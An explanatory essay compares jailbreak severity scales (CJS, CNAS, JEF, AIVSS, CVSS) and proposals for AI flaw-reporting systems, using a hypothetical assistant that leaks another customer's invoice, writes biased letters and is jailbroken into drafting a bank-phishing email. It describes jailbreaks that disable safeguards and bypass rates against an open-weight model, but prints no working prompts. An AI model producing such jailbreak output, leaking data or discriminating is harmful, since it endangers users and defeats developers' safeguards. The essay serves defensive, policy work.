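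CVSS works better when a jailbroken agent leaks somebody's data, as with the Copilot flaws, because the scorer can rate the loss of confidentiality. *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, by the bug-bounty company Intigriti, similarly concludes that CVSS is still the right tool for many AI security findings, but that safety findings need something more specific to each customer.

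### Anthropic's scale for cyber jailbreaks

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale it is developing with industry partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

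*Capability gain*, also called uplift, is how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available, such as vulnerability scanners, public collections of exploits and comparable AI models. Output gets the top score of 4 if it is as good as an expert's or greatly speeds up an expert's work, and if its misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if the model mixes good and bad answers that only an expert could tell apart.

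*Breadth* is the number of different targets, tasks and types of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.

*Ease of weaponization* is how little work it takes to turn a known technique into an attack. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that requires skilled prompting and many retries scores low. This axis concerns skill with language models rather than the hacking skill considered under capability gain, so an expert hacker may struggle to get a jailbreak working even if it would be very useful to them.

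*Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the highest score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets zero. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an intermediate score for techniques that a team of professional testers would find with ordinary effort.

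The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level, unless the capability gain is zero, in which case the jailbreak is CJS-0 however broad, easy or public it is. Mitchell reports that Anthropic gives CJS-0 to a jailbreak that produces an SQL injection example found in common tutorials, and CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

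The grader may also raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it if the jailbreak has already produced an alarming result, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known weaknesses. A grader can also raise the level when no fix is likely soon because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model. This last adjustment is sensible because jailbreaks are hard to patch. CVSS base scores have no equivalent.

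### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library. The flaw let an attacker take over a server by getting the server to log certain text. Security teams around the world rushed to patch it when it became public in December 2021.

Anthropic compares two hypothetical jailbreaks, each used to make an AI model find the Log4Shell flaw. The first happens when no other tool could find the flaw, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. The second happens today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in both cases. By contrast, Log4Shell itself still has a CVSS score of 10, because a base score doesn't fall as defenses improve.

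The example also shows that the floor prevents a grader from going below the calculated level, but a later grader can evidently start again and reach a lower one. A CJS level therefore means little without its date and a list of the tools the grader used for comparison.

The rule about zero gain could end the scoring too early. Weaker models could find the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5, so a grader who looked only at Amazon's report might have stopped at CJS-0 without considering breadth. But officials worried about what the technique might do on harder code. Graders therefore need to try a technique on difficult targets before deciding that it adds nothing.

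### Four other proposals

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system covers capability gain, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes. But Anthropic helped found the Forum, so the overlap is weak evidence that other experts would independently choose the same criteria.

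The think tank CNAS suggested four axes of its own a few days before Anthropic published CJS. *Universality* is how widely the jailbreak works, from a single prompt, through many prompts in one domain, to several domains. *Depth* is how long an interaction it works for, from one question and answer, through a longer conversation, to an agent carrying out a long task. *Unlocks* is how dangerous the output is, from minor or already available material to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach. *Diffusion* is how many people could use the jailbreak: one sophisticated team, moderately capable groups that share methods, anyone able to apply a published technique, or anyone able to copy a published prompt.

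CNAS assigns no points or weights to its four axes. It wants officials to judge each jailbreak on all four and choose a response to match, which leaves them plenty of discretion.

0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, has a formula. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, $V$ is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak works on, $M$ is the share of tested models, $R$ is the share of tested subjects, and $F$ is the average quality of the output, from 0 to 1:

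$$\text{JEF} = 10 \times (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)$$

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average quality of 80%, and scores 6.95. The test subjects include a nerve agent, anthrax, two illegal drugs and the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book. To earn a bounty, the output has to score at least 70% on one of the dangerous subjects or 80% on Harry Potter. The jailbreak must also work on at least one model from outside xAI, Mistral and Cohere, because 0DIN found that those companies' models broke the rules too readily. Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, says that 0DIN uses the framework to sort hundreds of submissions a month, so the framework has been used far more in practice than a draft like CJS.

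OWASP, which publishes the top-ten list of risks for language-model applications, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project, describes version 0.8 as a numerical scoring system for a broad range of AI vulnerabilities, including data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data). AIVSS focuses first on the security risks of agents.

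| Scale | What raises the grade | Result | Biological and chemical hazards | What an agent can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability; ease of attack | 0 to 10 | Not counted | Counted if data or systems lose protection |
| CJS | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Five levels | Outside its scope | No axis for it |
| CNAS | Universality, depth, unlocks, diffusion | Four judgements with no total | Counted under unlocks | Partly, under depth |
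| JEF | Vendors, models and subjects affected; quality of output | 0 to 10 | Among the test subjects | Not counted |
| AIVSS | Severity and exploitability, adapted to AI | Numerical score | Not its focus | Agents' risks are its first focus |

### Weapons and agents

CJS's scoring would have to change for it to cover chemical weapons. Its top score for capability gain goes to output that helps experts, which makes sense for hacking, where an expert with a better tool can do enormous damage. With chemical weapons, Anthropic has worried particularly about people with no scientific training. Synthesis instructions that a professional chemist already knows might be what such a person lacks, and a grader who measured only the help to experts would score them too low. JEF and the CNAS axes can both be used for weapons, but JEF has a different serious flaw.

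Most of the scales don't handle agents well. Resilient Cyber points out that jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is very different from using the same jailbreak on an agent that can change a company's live systems. It says CJS should account for the systems and data a jailbroken model can reach and the actions it can take unsupervised. CNAS considers how long a task the jailbroken agent can carry out, but not whose permissions it has.

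The developer often can't know those permissions, because its customers choose them. A hospital that has connected a model to patient records would have to adjust the developer's grade for its own agent. CVSS already lets organisations adjust base scores this way, but Resilient Cyber says most never do. A hospital that mistook the unadjusted grade for a complete one could be falsely reassured. It would be safer to publish two grades, one for a model that can only talk and one for a model with common tools such as email and code.

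### What happens when graders add the scores

CJS and JEF both add up scores for quite different things. That may seem careless, since a jailbreak's danger looks more like a product. If nobody can get hold of a technique, it hardly matters how many tasks it would work on. But Anthropic describes its scale as logarithmic in spirit, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them:

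$$\log(g \times b \times w \times d) = \log g + \log b + \log w + \log d$$

The seriousness of a jailbreak is roughly the product of four quantities: the help an attacker gets from one use (the capability gain), the number of tasks the technique works on, how easily attackers can operate it, and how many of them can obtain it. If each extra point on an axis stands for several times as much of one of these quantities, adding points amounts to multiplying the quantities. No finite score on such a scale can represent zero, which may be why capability gain needs a separate rule that ends the scoring when there is none.

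The upper limit is a bigger problem. The maximum score for capability gain is 4, so expert-level help with robbing one bank and expert-level help with blacking out a country could both score 4. Suppose a researcher confidentially reports a jailbreak whose only use is to find a vulnerability as serious as Log4Shell. It would score zero for breadth and discoverability, and little for ease of weaponization if it took many attempts. A public jailbreak that makes many minor hacking tasks slightly easier could plausibly get a higher total.

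Anthropic's scale lets a grader raise the level for a severe output even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. This should prevent the worst mistakes, but it leaves the grading of the most dangerous narrow jailbreaks to individual discretion, which a scale is supposed to reduce.

JEF has no such override, and its formula doesn't account for how dangerous the subject is. 0DIN's rules set $R$ to zero for a jailbreak that works on only one subject, so one that gets every tested model to reproduce Harry Potter perfectly, but works on nothing else, scores $10 \times (0.25 + 0.15 + 0 + 0.3)$, or 7.0. If ten models from five vendors are tested, a jailbreak that gets a perfect nerve agent synthesis from only one of them scores $10 \times (0.05 + 0.015 + 0 + 0.3)$, or 3.65. A company that fixed the highest-scoring jailbreaks first would therefore fix the Harry Potter one before the nerve agent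 one. 0DIN lists dangerousness among the things its score reflects, but $F$ measures only how good the output is.

Breadth is sometimes part of the hazard with weapons, because making a weapon takes many steps. One answer may be useless without the others, or it may be the only one a well-prepared attacker still needs. Graders could handle both cases by starting with the worst harm that testers have shown the jailbreak makes possible, and then limiting how much the other axes can change the grade. A widely shared jailbreak for copying novels could then never outrank a secret one for making nerve agents.

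### Is a moving baseline fair?

Comparing a jailbreak with other available tools follows Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to measure marginal risk. It also keeps developers from spending effort on fixes that wouldn't protect anyone.

Other companies' carelessness can lower a jailbreak's grade. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques that failed against Claude's safeguards got past GLM-5.3's between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). An attacker who can run GLM-5.3 has less to gain from jailbreaking Claude, so a grader using CJS would be correct to give some jailbreaks of Claude a lower score than before GLM-5.3 came out, even though nobody is any safer.

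Measuring capability gain against what attackers can get elsewhere becomes circular when one jailbreak works on several companies' chatbots. Suppose it gets three of them to write an exploit that no other tool can produce. Each company could correctly point out that the exploit is available from the other two, so all three would rate the capability gain as zero. JEF instead raises the score as a jailbreak affects more vendors and models, which together account for up to 40% of the total. This is more accurate, because a jailbreak that works on more chatbots gives attackers more options and defenders more to fix.

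A simple rule would remove the circularity. Graders should count what other hosted models do in normal use as already available, but not what they do when jailbroken, because their developers can still fix those jailbreaks. Graders should also count everything an open-weight model can do with its refusals removed, because nobody can recall the copies. Under this rule, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 would lower the capability gain from jailbreaking Claude, but a weakness shared by three hosted chatbots would not.

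A developer can also move the baseline by changing what it permits. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 do some of the vulnerability discovery that it restricted on Fable 5. A user who needed a jailbreak to get that work from Fable 5 in July could get it from Fable 5.1 by September with an ordinary request.

Those who want a fixed standard could use the developers' own safety frameworks. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that these set capability thresholds, and a developer adds safeguards once a model has crossed one and could enable serious harm without them. All the Forum's members have published such a framework and list advanced cyber threats in it as a key risk. A grader could ask whether a jailbreak defeats the safeguards that a threshold required, and the answer wouldn't change if a competitor released a model with weak safeguards.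 This test would show whether the developer had kept its commitment, while capability gain would show how much an attacker benefits. A government would want to know both because they can differ.

### Would two graders agree?

A shared scale is of little use if the grade depends on who applies it. Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database gave the Copilot flaw EchoLeak different scores, even though both used CVSS, which has a fixed formula.

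CJS graders will probably agree most about breadth and ease of weaponization, since they can try the technique on a list of tasks and count the attempts. Capability gain is harder to grade because it requires estimating what an attacker could have done without the model. In a study described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI changes the risk factors in one attack scenario, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator and then estimated again. Their confidence varied widely. These specialists had a defined scenario and time to talk, whereas a company's staff might have to grade an unfamiliar jailbreak in an afternoon.

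JEF should give more consistent results, because software scores the output by checking for particular content. But those scores can be consistently too high, because synthesis instructions can mention the right materials and conditions and still contain a mistake that makes them fail in a laboratory. A chemist might notice the mistake, though two chemists might disagree about how much it matters.

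A finder and a developer may disagree about whether a result is a jailbreak at all, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* illustrates. A scale that starts at zero helps a little, because the two sides can record a trivial bypass as CJS-0 instead of arguing about whether to call it a jailbreak. Whoever maintains a scale should give the same old reports to several independent graders and publish how much their scores differ before any government ties a penalty to the scores.

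### Should developers grade their own jailbreaks?

Software makers commonly score their own bugs, and they aren't always lenient. For example, Microsoft's score for EchoLeak was the higher of the two it received. AI developers also know things that outsiders don't, including what the model can do with its safeguards off and whether anyone has used the jailbreak.

Outsiders can check a CVSS score more easily than a developer's score for capability gain. Anyone with a copy of the billing program Quillbook can reproduce its invoice bug and work out a CVSS score from public definitions. To check a capability gain score, an outsider needs the jailbreak, which is often secret, and a way to run the same tasks on other models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that even FAR.AI, which tests many developers' models before release, sees companies listen to its findings but then dispute how severe they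 are and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

Anthropic has a stake in how CJS treats capability gain. Its main defence of Fable 5 in June was that other models could find the same flaws. Three weeks later it proposed a scale on which a jailbreak scores zero if that argument is correct. The argument may still be right, and Anthropic published the scale, so anyone can criticise it. But a company shouldn't be the only judge of a question that decides whether its own product stays on sale.

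CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce and grade jailbreaks. Both have the expertise and can handle secret material, but governments have interests too. The administration they belong to restricted Fable 5 while it was in several disputes with Anthropic, and it never published the assessment behind that decision. If the agencies also kept their reasons secret, their grades would be little easier to check than a company's.

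Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent standards organisation to own the scale, as FIRST owns CVSS, and suggests AIVSS as the most natural home. Resilient Cyber's author discloses having helped found AIVSS, but the argument for an independent owner applies whichever organisation is chosen. Without one, each developer and regulator may end up with a different scale, as happened with software before CVSS. Even then, the developer could still produce the first grade, provided that it publishes the score and reasoning for each axis and that somebody with access to the jailbreak can challenge them.

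### From a severity score to a decision

The longest-running complaint about CVSS is that people use it to measure risk. A severity score describes how bad a bug could be. The risk to a particular hospital also depends on whether attackers are using the bug, whether they can reach the affected machine and what the machine does. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which bugs to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. For years, US federal agencies nevertheless set their repair deadlines largely by CVSS score.

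Security teams have since added other measures, such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses more than 1,400 pieces of data about a vulnerability to estimate the probability that somebody will exploit it within the next 30 days. Organisations that rely on EPSS can reportedly cover the same risk with one eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based approach requires. But EPSS doesn't account for how important the affected machine is to its owner.

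The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) went further in directive BOD 26-04, which replaced the CVSS-based rules for federal agencies with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). SSVC is a decision tree rather than a points system. The user answers a few questions, such as whether anyone is already exploiting the bug and whether attackers could automate the attack. The answers lead to an action, such as waiting for the next routine update or fixing the bug at once. Different organisations can use different trees, because the maker of a product and a hospital that runs it have different decisions to make.

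A chatbot developer using a decision tree might first ask whether the jailbreak gives attackers serious help that they can't easily get elsewhere. If it doesn't, the developer adds it to the examples for the next round of training. If it does, the developer checks whether the technique is public or its own logs show anyone using it. If so, it lowers the blocking threshold that day and accepts complaints about blocked harmless requests. If not, it can keep the report secret and spend two weeks training a classifier that blocks few harmless requests. A hospital's tree would start with what its AI agent can read and change, and might end with disconnecting the agent from patient records until the developer has a fix.

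A decision tree avoids some of the problems with adding scores. A secret jailbreak for nerve agents and a public one for copying novels go down different branches, so nobody has to decide how much of one harm equals the other. Whoever uses a tree must also say in advance what each answer will lead to, which neither Anthropic nor the government had done before June. But somebody still has to decide what counts as serious help, so the disagreements about capability gain would remain.

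SSVC's decision trees also depend on data, which Resilient Cyber warns is incomplete even for ordinary software. The data on jailbreaks is less complete still. Firms attacked through a bug in Quillbook may notice and tell others, but when somebody jailbreaks a hosted chatbot, usually only the developer has the logs. The hospital and the government therefore can't tell whether anyone is using the jailbreak unless the developer tells them.

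## Should AI flaws have their own reporting system?

A severity scale is useful only if somebody receives the report. People who find jailbreaks often have nowhere to send them, and a company that receives one may not tell other companies whose models have the same weakness. Some researchers want a reporting system for AI flaws in general, including biased answers and other failures that involve no attacker. Others would rather extend security teams' existing arrangements. The two proposals overlap a good deal, and the best design is probably one place to file reports, with separate teams to handle them.

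### When is a wrong answer a flaw?

One example is enough to confirm a bug like Quillbook's missing invoice check. But *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that everyone expects a machine-learning model to make some mistakes. An email provider learns little from a report that one spam message got past its filter, and much more from a report of an easy way to get any message through. Some mistakes are unacceptable even once, while others, such as bias, show up only across many examples.

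Suppose Quillbook's maker adds an assistant that drafts letters to customers whose payments are late. The assistant runs on another company's model. Mara, who uses Quillbook in her shop, suspects that it is harsher to people with foreign names. She has it draft 200 letters that differ only in the name. It threatens legal action in 20 of the 100 letters to people with foreign names and in 10 of the other 100.

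Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. But if Mara had tried 30 kinds of letter and reported only the worst, even an unbiased assistant would have had nearly an 80% chance of showing at least one such gap. Quillbook's maker can't tell from the 200 letters whether she tested only one kind or picked the worst of many.

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as any "unexpected model behavior" that falls outside the model's stated intent and scope. The vendor would state both in a model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it works. The intent is the model's purpose, with measurable promises where possible. The scope covers its limits, including known problems that the vendor can't or won't fix in the next year. Quillbook's card might include a promise that names don't affect the letters, along with the largest difference allowed.

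A finder would submit sample inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an explanation of how they contradict the card. The vendor would check the samples and accept or reject the report. The finder could appeal a rejection to an independent panel, which could ask the vendor for fuller data and examine anything confidential in private. In Mara's case, the panel could ask for a random sample of letters to see whether the gap persists. Once the vendor or the panel accepted a report, the system would keep its samples and rerun them periodically, because an old flaw can return in a later version of the model.

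A panel could also help with jailbreaks, since finders and developers often disagree about them. If a developer promises in a model's card that the model won't explain how to make chemical weapons, one detailed synthesis from the model is enough to contradict the promise, without statistics.

The weakness of this scheme is that the vendor writes the card and could list jailbreaks among the model's known limitations, so that no jailbreak would count as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues note that Mistral released a base model, meant for others to adapt, with a card too sparse for their process. They would add to the card any use that becomes common enough, even if the vendor had not planned for it. A vendor could then not disown a popular use of its model, but it could still decline to promise any safeguards. Their definition also includes the word "unexpected", which fits jailbreaks poorly because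 every developer now expects them.

### A wider definition and a single form

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, uses a definition that avoids both problems. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. They credit several earlier works, including the paper by Cattell's team and a 2025 paper by Longpre.

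This is very close to the second half of the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, except that the policy does not have to be a *security* policy. By this definition, the man who got a toxic synthesis from a chatbot has found a flaw, whatever one thinks of the older argument. Including implicit policies also makes it harder for a developer to avoid the definition by promising nothing. But a chatbot that tells a rude joke may have a flaw too, so somebody still has to sort the reports.

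The team included staff from CERT/CC's parent institute, as well as Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued in 2024 that most defences belong outside the model. The team compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 people at 32 organisations. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, and MITRE ATLAS's had 53. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

Most forms also omitted details that developers said they needed. If a report names only "Claude", Anthropic doesn't know which version the finder used, whether an extended reasoning mode was on, or whether the finder reached the model through Anthropic's website or another company's product. Only two of the systems included a question about whether the finder had published the problem or was about to, although this matters a great deal when deciding what to fix first.

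Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) report in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that several researchers asked their team where to report flaws that affected more than one developer. Often the answer was to fill in a different form for each developer. They estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

FLARE-AI replaces these forms with one. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the finder to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even holding such evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the finder must provide six pieces of information and sees further questions only where they apply.

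The tool then writes a report in a format that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the product and the problem. The finder can change the recipients or just download the report. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, so it is a less attractive target for thieves than a database of unfixed flaws would be.

The reporting tool's suggested recipients could be dangerous, because they can include incident databases that publish what they receive. Publishing is fine for a report about a biased letter, but not for a working universal jailbreak for biological weapons. A careful finder would remove the database from the list, but someone filing their first report might not. The tool should probably leave public databases off the list whenever the finder says an attacker could use the flaw.

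FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched on 1 July 2026, and it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them. Longpre and colleagues had tested early versions with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws. The team hadn't yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### Extending what security already has

In the 2021 talk *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, the Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent, asked what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE identifiers. CERT/CC has since used its ordinary procedures to handle several jailbreaks, including the pair that affected eight chatbots. That experience suggests that an existing coordinator can accept such reports, though CERT/CC struggled to show readers which products were still affected.

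Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the norms of software security applied much more fully to jailbreaks. They object to the missing channels and to the confidentiality agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic require in their programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed, and OpenAI's cover every prompt, answer and finding. A participant who discovers that a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn the competitor. Coordinated disclosure, by contrast, sets an end date for the secrecy and usually lets the finder tell other affected companies before then.

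A company can accept jailbreak reports without requiring a confidentiality agreement, as Anthropic does in its newer channel for cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can use the channel, report the same jailbreak to other companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let companies keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They also want independent experts to hear appeals about severity. A developer could overrule them only with its leaders' approval, and would have to count these cases in its published statistics. This is close to the panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed, even though Barton-Cooper and Gleave start from security practice.

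In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports all year, check who submitted them, and grade them with help from outside specialists. It would tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a temporary embargo to allow time for repairs. Developers could share examples through it for training their classifiers. After the embargo, the finder could publish and receive a developer-funded bounty, and the clearinghouse would publish how often people jailbreak each model and how long fixes take.

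A clearinghouse that notified all affected developers at once would have avoided the staggered notices in CERT/CC's 2025 case. If it published repair times, a hospital could also compare suppliers, which it can't do now. But a clearinghouse can't make a company repair anything. If a developer ignored a report, the clearinghouse could publish the company's name and the flaw's severity but withhold the method. That would keep some pressure on the developer without showing anyone how to exploit the flaw.

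The identity checks are harder to justify. FLARE-AI lets people report anonymously, and someone who broke a company's usage policy to find a jailbreak may be afraid to give their name. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the usual promises not to pursue good-faith researchers may not cover jailbreaks. It makes sense to check the identity of anyone who will receive dangerous material or a payment, but someone who only wants to report a jailbreak should be able to do so anonymously.

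Informing governments at the same time has a similar drawback. CNAS goes further and would have government bodies receive the reports directly. Either arrangement would warn officials earlier about a serious jailbreak, but after the Fable 5 episode it would also discourage some people who find jailbreaks from reporting them.

### What the existing channels carry

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, already has a private channel for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Its members agreed to share this information in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, which lists jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability. By February 2026 members had used the channel to share collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*.

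The agreement between companies to share reports is encouraging, because Longpre and colleagues had found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. However, it covers only national security and public safety risks, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), so a biased answer wouldn't normally qualify. Someone outside the companies who finds a flaw also has to interest one member before the others hear about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement.

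The US government has a clearinghouse too, but it is for software vulnerabilities. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order of 2 June, told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the National Security Agency, CISA and others. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for vulnerabilities, confirm the findings and help distribute patches. The "AI" in its name refers mainly to the models that now find bugs in ordinary software. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks, though ten days later the government restricted Fable 5 because of one.

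The clearinghouse opened in July as Gold Eagle, and the White House (2026) said at its launch that it had begun taking in and prioritising vulnerabilities. It uses VINCE, the platform through which CERT/CC shares reports with affected companies. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert published in September by the law firm Wiley Rein, explained that Gold Eagle doesn't replace existing disclosure programmes or the channels for reporting an attack in progress. A flaw that lets a stranger read a user's mail through an AI agent could probably be reported to Gold Eagle as a software vulnerability, but nothing in the order suggests that the same is true of a jailbreak that gets a model to help with chemical weapons.

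Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, thinks a clearinghouse could be valuable if it confirms reports, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected. But she told Cybersecurity Dive (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that CERT/CC doesn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size, and that a large store of unpatched vulnerabilities would tempt hackers. A store of working jailbreaks might tempt them even more, because a jailbreak may work as soon as someone pastes it into a chatbot, while someone who steals a description of a software bug often still has to write an exploit.

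### What European law requires

Two European Union laws might require a company to report a jailbreak. Neither names jailbreaks, and both place the duty on companies, so they don't give someone who finds a jailbreak anywhere to report it.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns of an "actively exploited" vulnerability in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours, give more detail within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

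The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. This is broader than the first half of the CVE definition because it doesn't require a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The text doesn't settle whether a jailbreak for chemical weapons qualifies. The EU's definition of a cyber threat covers harm to "other persons" as well as to systems and their users, which could be read to include such a jailbreak. But the threat must still be a *cyber* threat, and a recipe for a poison arguably isn't one.

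The duty to report is much narrower. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. Amazon's researchers and FAR.AI's testers weren't malicious, so their findings wouldn't trigger the duty. A criminal who used the same jailbreak would be exploiting it on the developer's servers, through an account he was entitled to use. The Act doesn't specify whether a user who bypasses a chatbot's safeguards still has permission to use it.

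The Act's coverage of chatbots is also unclear. It applies to products and the remote processing they depend on, so if a chatbot has a phone app, the Act probably covers the developer's servers too. It may not cover a chatbot that people use only through a web page.

The AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents". These are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk AI systems report to national authorities, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office.

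A jailbreak that a tester finds and reports isn't a serious incident, because it hasn't caused any of these harms. If somebody used it to make a poison and killed a person, the death would probably count, because the definition covers harm caused "directly or indirectly", although the text doesn't specify how large a part the model must have played. The law therefore requires a report mainly after the harm has occurred.

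The AI Act gives some support to the view that jailbreaks are a security matter. Its introductory notes, which guide interpretation but don't create duties, list "circumvention of safety measures" among the things that cybersecurity protection for the most capable models should take into account. But the EU's lawmakers didn't link this to a duty to accept outsiders' reports.

FLARE-AI doesn't yet prepare reports for the AI Office. Its developers describe it as a tool for coordination, not legal compliance.

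### Three findings in one assistant

While checking the letters for bias, Mara also finds a jailbreak that gets Quillbook's assistant to write a convincing email posing as a bank. The same technique fails on every other forbidden request she tries. The assistant also shows her an invoice that isn't hers when she asks about it.

If each kind of problem has its own reporting system, Mara reports the leak to the security address of Quillbook's maker. An engineer reproduces it that afternoon and changes the assistant to look up invoices through the customer's own account. The leak gets a CVE identifier, and firms that run Quillbook install the update.

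Mara has less success reporting the jailbreak. Quillbook's maker tells her the problem lies in the model, and the model's developer accepts reports only of universal jailbreaks concerning biology. She presses a thumbs-down button and hears nothing more. She reports the biased letters to a public incident database, which records them but can't make anyone reply. By now she has described the same product three times, and the model's developer may not know about any of her findings.

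With a single system, Mara describes the product once and adds the three problems. Each still needs its own record because the remedies differ: a change to Quillbook's code for the leak, a retrained classifier for the jailbreak, and new instructions or training for the letters. But the coordinator can tell both companies about all three. The coordinator can also try the jailbreak on other products that use the same model, and ask for the random sample needed to judge the letters.

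The single system could also prolong the leak. Suppose the coordinator handles reports in the order they arrive and has a three-week backlog. Other customers' invoices would stay exposed for three weeks, even though Quillbook's own engineer could have fixed the leak in an afternoon. Mara should therefore still be able to report the leak directly to Quillbook's maker, as most people who find software bugs do now.

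### Lost reports and crowded queues

Security teams have good reason to worry about receiving many more reports. In June 2026, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 high-severity and critical software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. At a meeting in July, participants told the CVE Program (2026) that the growing volume was adding work at every stage, from checking reports to assigning identifiers. CERT/CC would receive reports from both Gold Eagle and FLARE-AI, so the same few analysts could have to divide their time between complaints about chatbots and vulnerabilities in hospital software.

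Suppose a shared desk gets 1,000 reports about AI systems in a month. Of these, 900 concern rude, biased or mistaken answers, 90 are narrow jailbreaks, and ten are data leaks or universal jailbreaks. If an analyst spends half an hour on each, the desk needs 500 hours, or about three full-time people, and an urgent report may wait behind hundreds of others. Sorting the reports first, at one minute each, takes about 17 hours and lets a specialist see the ten urgent ones the same day.

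FLARE-AI's opening questions do part of this sorting, but they wouldn't separate Mara's leak from her jailbreak, because someone with bad intentions could use either. Finders will also misjudge their own reports. A useful form would have them say whether the problem exposes someone else's data, and whether the technique works on many dangerous requests or only one. Those answers could determine whether the report goes to a security engineer, a weapons specialist or a team that studies bias.

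The Frontier Model Forum (2026) gives another reason to keep some functions separate. It warns that people confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and that a single mechanism for all three may be too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight. Companies share a new jailbreak with each other to prevent harm, and a company retraining its classifier can't wait for an official inquiry. Incident reports go to a regulator after the harm, within a fixed period, and the regulator usually doesn't send information back. It also doesn't need every working jailbreak to investigate a death.

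This is an argument for separate procedures and access rules, but it doesn't justify making the finder work out which procedure applies. As long as reports reach different queues, it is better to accept too many than too few, because an unnecessary report takes a few minutes to discard, while an unreported universal jailbreak for biological weapons can stay in use for months.

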